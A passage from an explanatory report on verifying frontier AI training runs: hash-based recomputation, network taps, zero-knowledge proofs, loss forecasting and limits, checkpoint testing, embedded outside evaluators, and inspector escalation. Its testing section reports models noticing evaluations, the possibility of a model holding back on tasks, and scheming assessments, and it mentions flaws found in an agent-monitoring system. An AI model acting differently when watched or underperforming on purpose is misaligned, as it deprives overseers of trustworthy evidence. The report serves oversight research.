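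These errors make it hard to assign blame. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, while an agreement that treats every bug as a breach will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes learning the typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on stages of further disclosure. The pattern of failures should also help. Failures concentrated in one kind of training data would be suspicious, because hardware faults ought to be scattered or to follow known weak components. No one has yet shown that a test can reliably distinguish hardware faults from cheating.

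### Checking without giving away the model

A hash reveals nothing valuable, but recomputation requires giving the checker the weights, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Encrypting them in transit doesn't help much because, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes, the checker has to decrypt the weights to run the computation.

Shavit's solution is a neutral cluster, cut off from the outside world and without permanent storage. The developer brings its files to the cluster, which checks them against the filed hashes, reruns the chosen segments and outputs only a pass or a fail. To do this, a national regulator mostly needs secure rooms and legal duties. It is much harder between rival governments, because each has to believe that the other has not tampered with the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls shared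 trusted computers "a tall order".

Cankaya proposes a check intended to work without new chips or a machine that both sides trust. Network taps would copy the traffic on the cables to a group of servers, which would hash it and send only the hashes to the inspector. A simple glass splitter would give the developer the same output, so that it could confirm that nothing else was leaving. Later the inspector would choose hashes at random, and the developer would load the matching data into a sealed room on its own premises. At least three computers from separate suppliers, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party, would repeat the work. No result would leave the room unless they all agreed. Ordinary AI chips could do the heavy calculation because they would not have the expected answer, and a much simpler device would make the comparison.

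Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Most of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges, for example, copy and record their network traffic with taps. But the design suits serving models to users better than training them, because text going in and out of a small group of servers is easy to capture, while the exchanges between chips during training are enormous and never leave the cluster. To check training, the inspector would have to put the boundary around the entire cluster or tap its fastest internal links. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is still testing whether simple splitters work at those speeds.

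The system could also include a test of idle chips. The inspector fills their memory with random data and then requests parts of it at unpredictable moments. If the chips return the data fast enough, there was no room in memory for a hidden model. Filling the memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and interrupts their work, but the test could settle questions such as whether Example AI's spare H100s were really idle.

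Chipmakers could build the protection into the hardware instead. Some Nvidia chips already have a *trusted execution environment*, a mode designed to run only approved code and hide the data from the machine's owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that existing versions would withstand a well-resourced state. It prefers a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure beside the chip. In November 2024 it estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom chips for verification are six to ten years away. This difference in timing is the main argument for retrofitting.

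### Proving the arithmetic without showing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer convince an inspector that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. It would remove the need for a neutral cluster, because the inspector could check the proof on an ordinary computer. The obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Earlier systems could prove a single pass through a model of up to 13 billion weights, and Baker and colleagues estimate that such methods take about 500,000 times as much computation as training itself.

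Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid most of that work by proving only random samples. Before the run, the developer commits to its starting weights, data and a private description of the model. At every step it files hashes of intermediate results, while a tap on the network independently hashes the traffic between servers. When the inspector challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and produces a proof for a few thousand randomly chosen numbers. With 4,605 samples, the same formula as before gives a chance of about one in 10²⁰ of missing an error in 1% of the numbers.

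The design suits a FLOP ceiling like the one in Example AI's declaration. Each proof would carry a running total of the computation so far, and no valid proof could exist once the total passed the ceiling. To catch a developer training for more steps than it admits, the inspector only has to compare the number of exchanges on the network with the number of declared steps, because the servers exchange results at every step. Using twice the declared data would also be hard to hide, because half the batches would contain data from outside the committed set, and seven random checks would find such a batch 99% of the time.

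For a run costing $100 million, the researchers estimate that the proofs would cost about $326,000 and that the developer's other costs, mostly for exact arithmetic, would be $2 million to $10 million. Proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips. The researchers calculated these figures for a model with 405 billion weights, using measurements from a much smaller one.

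They expect a working prototype in about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The most serious is that nobody has produced such a proof for the backward pass of a whole language model, the stage that calculates how to adjust each weight, in the number formats chips use. If that proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

So far the design also covers only *dense* models, which use all their weights for every fragment of text. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each fragment to a few of its many sub-networks, selected as it runs, and the inspector would need proof of those selections too. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest openly available models, are mixture-of-experts models, so this is a large gap. The design does not yet cover runs across several sites or the traffic between chips inside a server.

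### Why reinforcement learning is harder to recompute

In pretraining, the developer knows the data before the run begins and can commit to it by filing hashes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data during the run, such as a hundred programs to sort a list, so the developer can only commit to each batch of attempts after generating it and before using it to adjust the weights. This stops the developer from changing the batch later, but not from choosing which attempts to include.

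Rounding also causes more trouble when a model writes text than in pretraining, where a tiny difference changes the weights only slightly and a tolerance can allow for it. The software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and a tiny difference can change the choice. Every later word may then differ, and a program that passed its test may now fail. An inspector who repeats an honest developer's work can therefore get a completely different set of attempts.

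Filing the random seed for every attempt helps only if the model's arithmetic repeats exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) claims to achieve this for running models, so checking only requires comparing two texts. The system requires identical software versions throughout and switches off some chip features that increase speed.

An inspector can use less computation by feeding a recorded attempt to the committed checkpoint, rather than regenerating it, and looking at the probability of each word. Text from a different model will usually contain words to which the checkpoint assigns very low probability, and small rounding errors hardly affect the result. This is weaker evidence, because a developer that generated a thousand attempts and reported its favourite hundred would pass.

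Inspectors also need to check the scoring. A test script gives the same score every time if the developer controls its conditions, but many developers use another trained model as the judge. The judge then needs its own training record, which the inspector must also verify. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks with fixed scoring rules, such as mathematics and code. This would cover much of the training that makes models reason step by step, which is the part inspectors have most reason to worry about.

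### What exists and what is on paper

| Design | Built and tested | On paper | Overhead | What the inspector sees | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Recomputation, in research on proof of learning | Logging firmware, chip inspections, neutral cluster | Not measured | Hashes, then pass or fail | Any training on monitored chips, except that data for reinforcement learning can't be fixed in advance |
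| Choi and colleagues | Data tests against known forgeries | Use in a real inspection | Small; the developer mainly keeps records | Weights and data, unless the test runs in a sealed room | Which data trained the model |
| Cankaya | Separate parts, such as network taps | The complete system | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Hashes, then an agreed minimal result | Serving first; training needs a wider boundary or faster taps |
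| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Repeatable arithmetic on eight chips | Proofs of training, network hashing at full speed | Estimated 2–10% of training cost | Hashes and proofs | Dense pretraining at one site |

Some developers have built complete systems at a small scale, but nothing comparable is ready for the largest runs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working platform that records and signs hashes of the data, settings and finished model as part of the training process, so that an outsider can later detect changes. It handles data in tables and images, and the outsider has to trust the platform.

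Without any new hardware, a regulator could still ask Example AI to file a daily Merkle root for its checkpoints, data order and random seeds, and to keep the segments of the run that a public random number selects. Inspectors could then repeat those segments in a sealed room at the site and check that the results match within a tolerance they had set before the run by repeating some honest training. These measures should catch a developer that substitutes a weaker checkpoint or edits its records afterwards. A developer that ran a complete decoy in parallel, with its own consistent hashes, would still pass. Ruling out a decoy would take evidence from the chips or network that is outside the developer's control, or a count showing that the site had too few chips for a second run.

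## Judging capability from an unfinished model

An inspector with a genuine checkpoint knows which model the run is producing, but not what that model will be able to do when it is finished. Developers can usually forecast a model's loss before training starts, but its abilities are much harder to predict, so the inspector also has to test checkpoints during the run. A fast run leaves little time for that.

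### Forecasting the loss

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but each tenfold increase lowers it by less than the one before. With a fixed training recipe, the curve is usually close to this formula:

loss = floor + a ÷ compute^b

The *floor* is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. To estimate the floor, *a* and *b*, the developer trains several small models with the same recipe and fits the curve to their losses. Suppose Example AI trains three small models and measures their loss on code it held back from training.

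| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Drop from the row above | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.10 | | Measured |
| 10²³ | 1.00 | 0.10 | Measured |
| 10²⁴ | 0.92 | 0.08 | Measured |
| 10²⁵ | 0.856 | 0.064 | Forecast |
| 10²⁶ | 0.805 | 0.051 | Forecast |

Each drop is four fifths of the one before, so the company can fill in the last two rows without training anything larger. The same pattern gives a floor of 0.60. The three small runs together use about 1% of the compute of the main run.

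OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Example AI would also have a forecast of its model's final loss before filing its declaration, so the regulator should request it on the form. If a rule limited loss, the regulator would then know 30 days before the run started whether the model was likely to break it.

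Small measurement errors grow as the developer extrapolates. If Example AI had measured 0.925 instead of 0.920 for the largest of its small models, the same method would have given a final loss of 0.827 instead of 0.805. Developers reduce this problem by training many more than three small models. An inspector should ask for all of them, since a company could leave out the ones that made the forecast look worse.

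Once the run is under way, the inspector can compare its loss with the forecast. A loss well below the forecast suggests that the developer is using a better recipe than the one it declared. The comparison is a poor check on compute, however, because extra compute lowers the loss only slightly. If the developer secretly ran the chips at 50% utilisation instead of 35%, the run would use 43% more compute by day 33, but the loss would be only 0.007 lower.

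Because the curve is so flat, it is also hard to predict when a run will cross a loss limit. The second half of Example AI's run takes over 16 days and lowers the loss by about 0.014. If a rule forbade any loss below 0.82, the company would expect its run to cross the limit on day 16. If the actual loss were 0.01 higher than forecast, the run would cross on about day 25, and if it were 0.01 lower, on day 10. An inspector who needs 13 days to confirm a signal and halt the run cannot plan around a date that uncertain.

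A checkpoint saved before the developer lowers the learning rate will also have a higher loss than these dates assume, so one that measures 0.83 could fall below the 0.82 limit after a little more training. The inspector should ask the developer to train a copy of the checkpoint briefly at a low learning rate and measure its loss, and should compare that loss with the limit instead of the original one.

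### A shared limit on loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based on them. The author, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that loss after pretraining has for years tracked what models can do, while benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) become useless once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

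| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A recent model | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further "transformative" abilities, which he cannot name |

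Under the proposal, developers would first agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range and how outsiders should attack the safety case for them (the developer's structured argument that a model is safe). They would do this by the time anyone uses such a model. They would also commit not to cross certain limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements that he leaves open. According to PYMNTS, he set neither a first limit nor a date.

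He considers this urgent because AI may soon improve pretraining itself. OpenAI had posed open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 suddenly began producing important results. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. OpenAI's losses already fell steeply in 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

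A limit on loss would have an advantage over a FLOP threshold here. On Example AI's invented curve, cutting loss from 0.805 to 0.70 through compute alone would take about 1,600 times as much compute, so a developer would get there mainly through better methods, which a FLOP count misses. In remarks that thezvi quotes, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, speaking in a personal capacity, calls the metric "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

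Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses in using loss to judge capability. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about, it misses progress made after pretraining, and it is hard to compare between companies. Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach, and as models approach it, smaller drops in loss will mean larger gains in ability. A developer that cuts its loss from 0.80 to 0.70 has covered half the distance to a floor of 0.60, but 71% of the distance to a floor of 0.66. A regulator who treats every drop of 0.01 as equally important would therefore become less careful as the gains grew.

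Losses are hard to compare between models partly because models split text into fragments differently. A loss of 0.80 per fragment when fragments average four bytes is equivalent to a loss of 1.00 when they average five, because both are about 0.29 bits per byte (the loss divided by 0.693 and then by the number of bytes). An inspector who compared the raw figures would think the first model was much better. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests reporting bits per byte for this reason. He also published a loss of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, similar to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's method of splitting text and had OpenAI's permission to use its test data. Other developers would need a common test set that none of them had trained on.

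Pachocki admits in a footnote that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general ability, because of what OpenAI trained them on. This is a bigger problem for a limit based on this measure than for a graph of progress. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would have a reason to keep it high. A company could leave most code out of pretraining, report a high loss on a code test, and train the model on code afterwards. Inspectors could make this harder by measuring several kinds of text, keeping their own test set secret, and repeating the measurement after post-training.

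Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. His own objection is that nearly everything else about the models improved over the same period as loss and mathematical ability, so it is unclear how much of the jump in mathematics came from the drop in loss.

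Thezvi still wants every developer to publish its figures, even if at first they can only be compared between models from the same company. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, and he complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative. He concedes that the company may have legal reasons for silence, because it recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

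Inspectors can best use the loss as they use the FLOP total, as a trigger for testing. The expected window of 0.68 to 0.70 is 0.02 wide, slightly less than the forecast error that a single bad measurement caused in the earlier example. A developer aiming to stop just above the window could therefore easily end up inside it.

### From loss to abilities

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden gain in ability, because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it succeeds about once in 13 attempts, and at 99% it succeeds in three out of five. A test that records only whether the model finished the task would show almost no progress for a long time, then rapid progress.

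Inspectors can get earlier warning by scoring each step of a task. Suppose Example AI's model gets 93% of steps right at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 95% at 5 × 10²⁵. The share of wrong steps has fallen from 7% to 5%. If it falls by the same proportion when compute doubles again, the finished pretrained model will get about 96.4% of steps right and complete the whole task 16% of the time. At the first checkpoint, the model would have completed the whole task less than 3% of the time, so an inspector who ran it 20 times would more likely than not have seen no successes. This method fails if the model starts doing the task in a different way, or if one step is far harder than the others.

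Published forecasts of ability have had mixed results. In 2023, OpenAI used the same small models to predict both GPT-4's loss and its score on a set of short programming problems, and the score came out close to the prediction. It could not predict every ability this way. One set of questions described a bet and its outcome, then asked whether the bet had been wise given the odds at the time. Larger models had been doing worse on these questions because they judged the bet by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

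*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024) compares forecasts of a model's loss with forecasts of its average error on a collection of tests. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 small models and predicted the loss of two larger ones from experiments that used 300 times less compute. To predict the larger models' average error, they needed experiments that used only 20 times less compute. The larger of the two had only 6.9 billion weights, so neither figure is strong evidence of how far ahead a frontier developer could forecast.

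The smooth curves come from pretraining. For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) fitted S-shaped curves to models' scores during training and used them to predict the result of a run of up to 100,000 chip-hours. These curves level off, so a developer can estimate early how good a model will get with a given recipe. Example AI's planned ten days of reinforcement learning on 50,000 H100s would take 12 million chip-hours, 120 times as many as that run. A developer's internal forecasts may well be better than the published ones, and inspectors should ask to see them.

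None of these studies tested forecasts of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network, so they give no miss rate for the abilities that matter most to an inspector. OpenAI could not predict its models' cyber abilities from their loss. An inspector should use forecasts to decide when to test and how worried to be, but should not skip a test because a forecast is low.

### When to test

The first company policies tied tests to compute. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time *effective compute* doubled. Effective compute is actual compute adjusted for better algorithms, so the same amount of actual compute counts double if the algorithms are twice as efficient. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, required tests at every fourfold increase and also every three months. Developers could easily tell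 from their own logs when the next test was due.

AI companies' safety policies now rely mostly on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine say when or how often the company will test its models, typically before release, during training and after release. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when it tests. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before release and must be kept secure during development.

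A capability threshold describes the danger better than a multiple of compute does, but it does not determine when to test. If a company runs its main tests only just before release, as OpenAI's governance framework allows, its model can pass the threshold during training without the company knowing. The inspector therefore needs a rule with both a capability threshold to define the limit and a schedule for testing. Example AI's declaration already sets tests at fixed amounts of compute. I would add a test whenever the loss falls by 0.02 from the last tested checkpoint, since a better training recipe could make a model far more capable between two compute milestones.

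### Preparing a checkpoint for a test

Testing a pretraining checkpoint directly is a poor way to measure what it can do. The model has learned to continue text, but not to follow instructions, use software tools or work through a long task. If an inspector asks it how to find a flaw in a program, it may continue with three more questions, as if it were writing an exam. Someone who stole the checkpoint would fix this with some post-training, so an inspector who tests only the raw version will underestimate the danger.

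*Elicitation* means bringing out what a model can do. It usually starts with training the checkpoint on examples of instructions and good answers, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on the kind of task the inspector is worried about. The testers then connect the model to tools and let it try each task many times. OpenAI's 2023 draft already required fine-tuning for dangerous abilities before the tests. The inspector also needs a version that doesn't refuse requests, because a model that declines to help may still have the ability.

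The computation is manageable. At the old ratio of 1% of pretraining compute, Example AI's post-training would need 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about eight hours on all 100,000 H100s or just over three days on 10,000. If the developer has no spare chips, every test interrupts the run. Post-training on that scale may also miss much of what the final model will gain from reinforcement learning.

The human work probably takes longer than the computation. Engineers can reuse the post-training recipe from the last model, but they have to adjust it when the new one behaves differently. Experts have to read the model's attempts and decide whether a failure came from the model or from the test. Suppose post-training the checkpoint takes three days, running the tests takes five and interpreting the results takes two, for a total of ten days.

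| Checkpoint | Saved on the 33-day run | Results | Saved on the whole Abilene site | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | day 8 | day 18 | day 0.8 | day 10.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | day 16.5 | day 26.5 | day 1.6 | day 11.6 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | day 33 | day 43 | day 3.2 | day 13.2 |

When the first results arrive on day 18, the model has had more than twice as much compute as the version the inspector tested. If a decision and halt take another six days, it will have had nearly three times as much. At Abilene, every result comes after pretraining has ended. For results to arrive during training there, the developer would have to pause after each checkpoint until the inspector had finished, and a three-day run would take over a month.

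Inspectors can compensate for the delay by setting the alarm to trigger at a lower level of capability than the one they want to prevent. Anthropic's 2023 policy included such a buffer, with tests designed to trigger at slightly lower levels of capability than those that worried the company. In Example AI's case, the buffer has to cover a threefold increase in compute, plus the effect of reinforcement learning. Nobody can calculate precisely how much capability these will add, so a cautious inspector will choose a large buffer and accept more false alarms.

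The number of attempts matters too. If a checkpoint fails all 50 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate above 1% at the same confidence, the inspector needs about 300 failures in a row.

A model may also behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, counted how often OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 explicitly reasoned that they were under evaluation. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* (2025) reports that after training meant to reduce covert misbehaviour, the rate rose from 0.9% to 5.5% of samples for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. The researchers warned that this awareness could partly explain the improvement in the models' behaviour.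 They could count only the cases where the model wrote its suspicion down. Pachocki expects awareness of tests and of training to keep increasing as training loss falls, which would make the results harder to trust as the models become more important to test.

Early checkpoints are useful for comparison. If a model did a task at one checkpoint and fails at the next, an inspector has grounds to suspect that it is holding back, though training sometimes causes a model to lose an ability. *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 assessment in which Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints from before its release. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

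### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

A regulator without its own testing staff could rely on independent evaluators who already work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive promised such evaluators employee-like access in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data.

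| Evaluator | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models work covertly against OpenAI's intentions, and would OpenAI notice? | Agreed models, checkpoints, training data and records | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | How does the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run? | Samples of checkpoints and attempts, monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
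| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own behaviour tests after post-training good enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as they train? | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers, using Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The four current assessments all study how models behave rather than whether they have crossed a limit on dangerous abilities, so they would give little direct help to a regulator enforcing such a limit. They are still unusual in having access to checkpoints from a live project, since outsiders have mostly tested models shortly before release.

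Apollo is sending six people for four months under strict terms. They can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), and OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though not simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI staff outside a pre-approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). To publish something it learned from an employee, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to provide the statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

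Critics think the access falls well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could see the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but the agreed assessment covers one run. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. The evaluators can ask to talk to people who are not on the list.

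In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the full scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer while talks were still going on. Chen said the evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

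Even on Chen's account, one run is not enough for Apollo to assess all four claims that OpenAI asked it to, which include that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. The records of a single run may settle the first of these for that run, but not the second, which concerns every model that staff use. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be awkward for OpenAI but useful to a regulator, provided Apollo could explain which missing records had prevented a conclusion.

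A smaller exercise in the summer suggests what evaluators can find with deeper access. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed these in its production safeguards, but the researchers have not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators were not allowed to disclose what OpenAI had removed, a right that Apollo has now obtained in part.

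### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Anthropic gives METR more access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Anthropic reserves this arrangement for the highest of its three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. One is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

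METR staff outside the team cannot see its work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to check the team's reasoning.

METR had already shown that it was willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much information about the level of risk.

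The larger assessment concerned a threshold in Anthropic's own policy, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's August report said that its models had not reached it. METR's team worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal test scores, training and compute data, and staff. On 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

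The unreleased models were essential to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a sceptic looking only at public models could still argue that progress had hardly accelerated. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) Evaluators who wait for a release would have missed the main evidence. Some well-informed forecasters had also underestimated the speed-up. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

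The public has to take much of the report on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that it could help other developers. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, as Rodriguez also notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold.

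The report was also slow to appear. METR published it 85 days after arriving, and in that time Anthropic finished training at least one more model, so an inspector who needed the report to stop that model would have received it too late. METR's staff could have seen the internal scores much earlier, so the delay came largely from analysis, negotiation and drafting. A regulator should therefore ask embedded evaluators for a short confidential notice as soon as a checkpoint passes an agreed score, with the full report to follow. The regulator should also have a legal right to read the unredacted evidence, since trade secrets are no reason to withhold it from officials who are bound to keep them.

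## Deciding whether to inspect, pause or stop a run

An inspector may receive a worrying test score, an odd power reading or a checkpoint that does not match its hash. Stopping the run immediately could cost a lawful developer millions of dollars a day, but waiting for certainty could let a forbidden run finish. The choice depends heavily on how likely the warning is to be correct.

### How often an alarm is right

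Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of large runs break the rule, and that a check flags 90% of those and 5% of permitted runs. Out of 1,000 large runs, the check would flag 18 of the 20 that break the rule and 49 of the 980 that are permitted. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, would be correct.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

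If 2% of runs break the rule, the odds that a given run does are 1 to 49 before any alarm. Suppose a check flags 90% of the runs that break the rule and 5% of those that don't. An alarm from that check multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 49, which is a probability of 27%. An alarm from a second, independent check of the same quality multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 49, or 87%. Requiring both alarms misses more violations, because only 81% of the runs that break the rule are flagged by both checks.

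The probability of a violation before the alarm matters just as much. If only 0.5% of runs broke the rule, a single alarm would be right about 8% of the time. If a credible whistleblower had already raised the probability to 10%, the same alarm would raise it to 67%.

Two checks are seldom fully independent, because one innocent cause can set off both. If Example AI's declared power figure leaves out cooling, the utility's records and the inspector's meter will both show a higher figure, but the second discrepancy will add almost no evidence to the first. The table below shows how quickly such overlaps weaken the evidence, assuming the second check still catches 90% of real breaches.

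| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second check repeats | Probability that a double alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 87% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 40% |

If two independent checks each miss 10% of breaches, an inspector who acts on an alarm from either will miss only 1%. But a developer that has smoothed its power draw to hide a run has probably also prepared false records, so the real figure could be much closer to 10%. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence from a different source, preferably something the developer did not know the inspector would examine. For example, a staff member's account and a power reading work better together than two power readings.

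### Five responses

An inspector has milder options than stopping the run, and most of them also produce evidence. The times below are illustrative, and the first three add up to the seven days set aside in the earlier timetable for confirming a signal.

| Response | Evidence needed | Time | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the developer | One alarm | 1 day | A named contact and a duty to answer |
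| Request for data | An answer that does not explain the alarm | 2 days | Power to demand records |
| Inspection | Records that are missing or conflict with outside measurements | 4 days | Right to enter the site and test the model |
| Pause at the next checkpoint | Alarms from two different kinds of check, or a refused inspection | Hours; lapses after 7 days unless renewed | Power to order a temporary halt, with a quick appeal |
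| Stop, with the weights sealed | A confirmed breach | 5 days to decide, 1 to take effect | A final order from a government, court or treaty body |

Suppose on day 2 a meter at Example AI's site shows a lasting change in the rhythm of the power draw. The inspector asks whether the company has changed the number of chips, the batch size or the layout of the job. The cause may be innocent, such as a faulty network switch that forced engineers to rearrange the chips. If the answer is vague, the inspector asks for the training logs, the records of which jobs ran on which chips, and the recent checkpoint hashes.

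Inspectors can then test those records by counting the chips and recomputing part of the run. With 1,000 H100s, they could repeat 30 segments of 100 steps in about three and a half days, which gives a 95% chance of finding a false segment if a tenth of the run's segments are false. Refusing entry justifies a pause, because otherwise refusal would be the best strategy for any developer with something to hide. It isn't proof of a breach, since the developer may only be protecting its secrets.

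A pause at a checkpoint loses no work. The developer saves the weights and the optimiser's state, files the checkpoint's hash and stops the training job. Waiting for the next nightly checkpoint would let Example AI's run continue for at most another day, or 3% of its length. A 10²⁶ FLOP run using the whole Abilene site would complete almost a third of its training in a day, so an order to pause it should require an immediate save. A fast electricity meter can confirm a pause in pretraining, because the regular swings in power use stop, but it is less useful during reinforcement learning.

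Sealing the weights means putting every checkpoint into storage that neither the developer nor the inspector can open alone. The inspector compares the checkpoints with the filed hashes to make sure none is missing. Sealing cannot rule out a copy that the developer made earlier, and training could resume from that copy, so the order also has to cover the chips.

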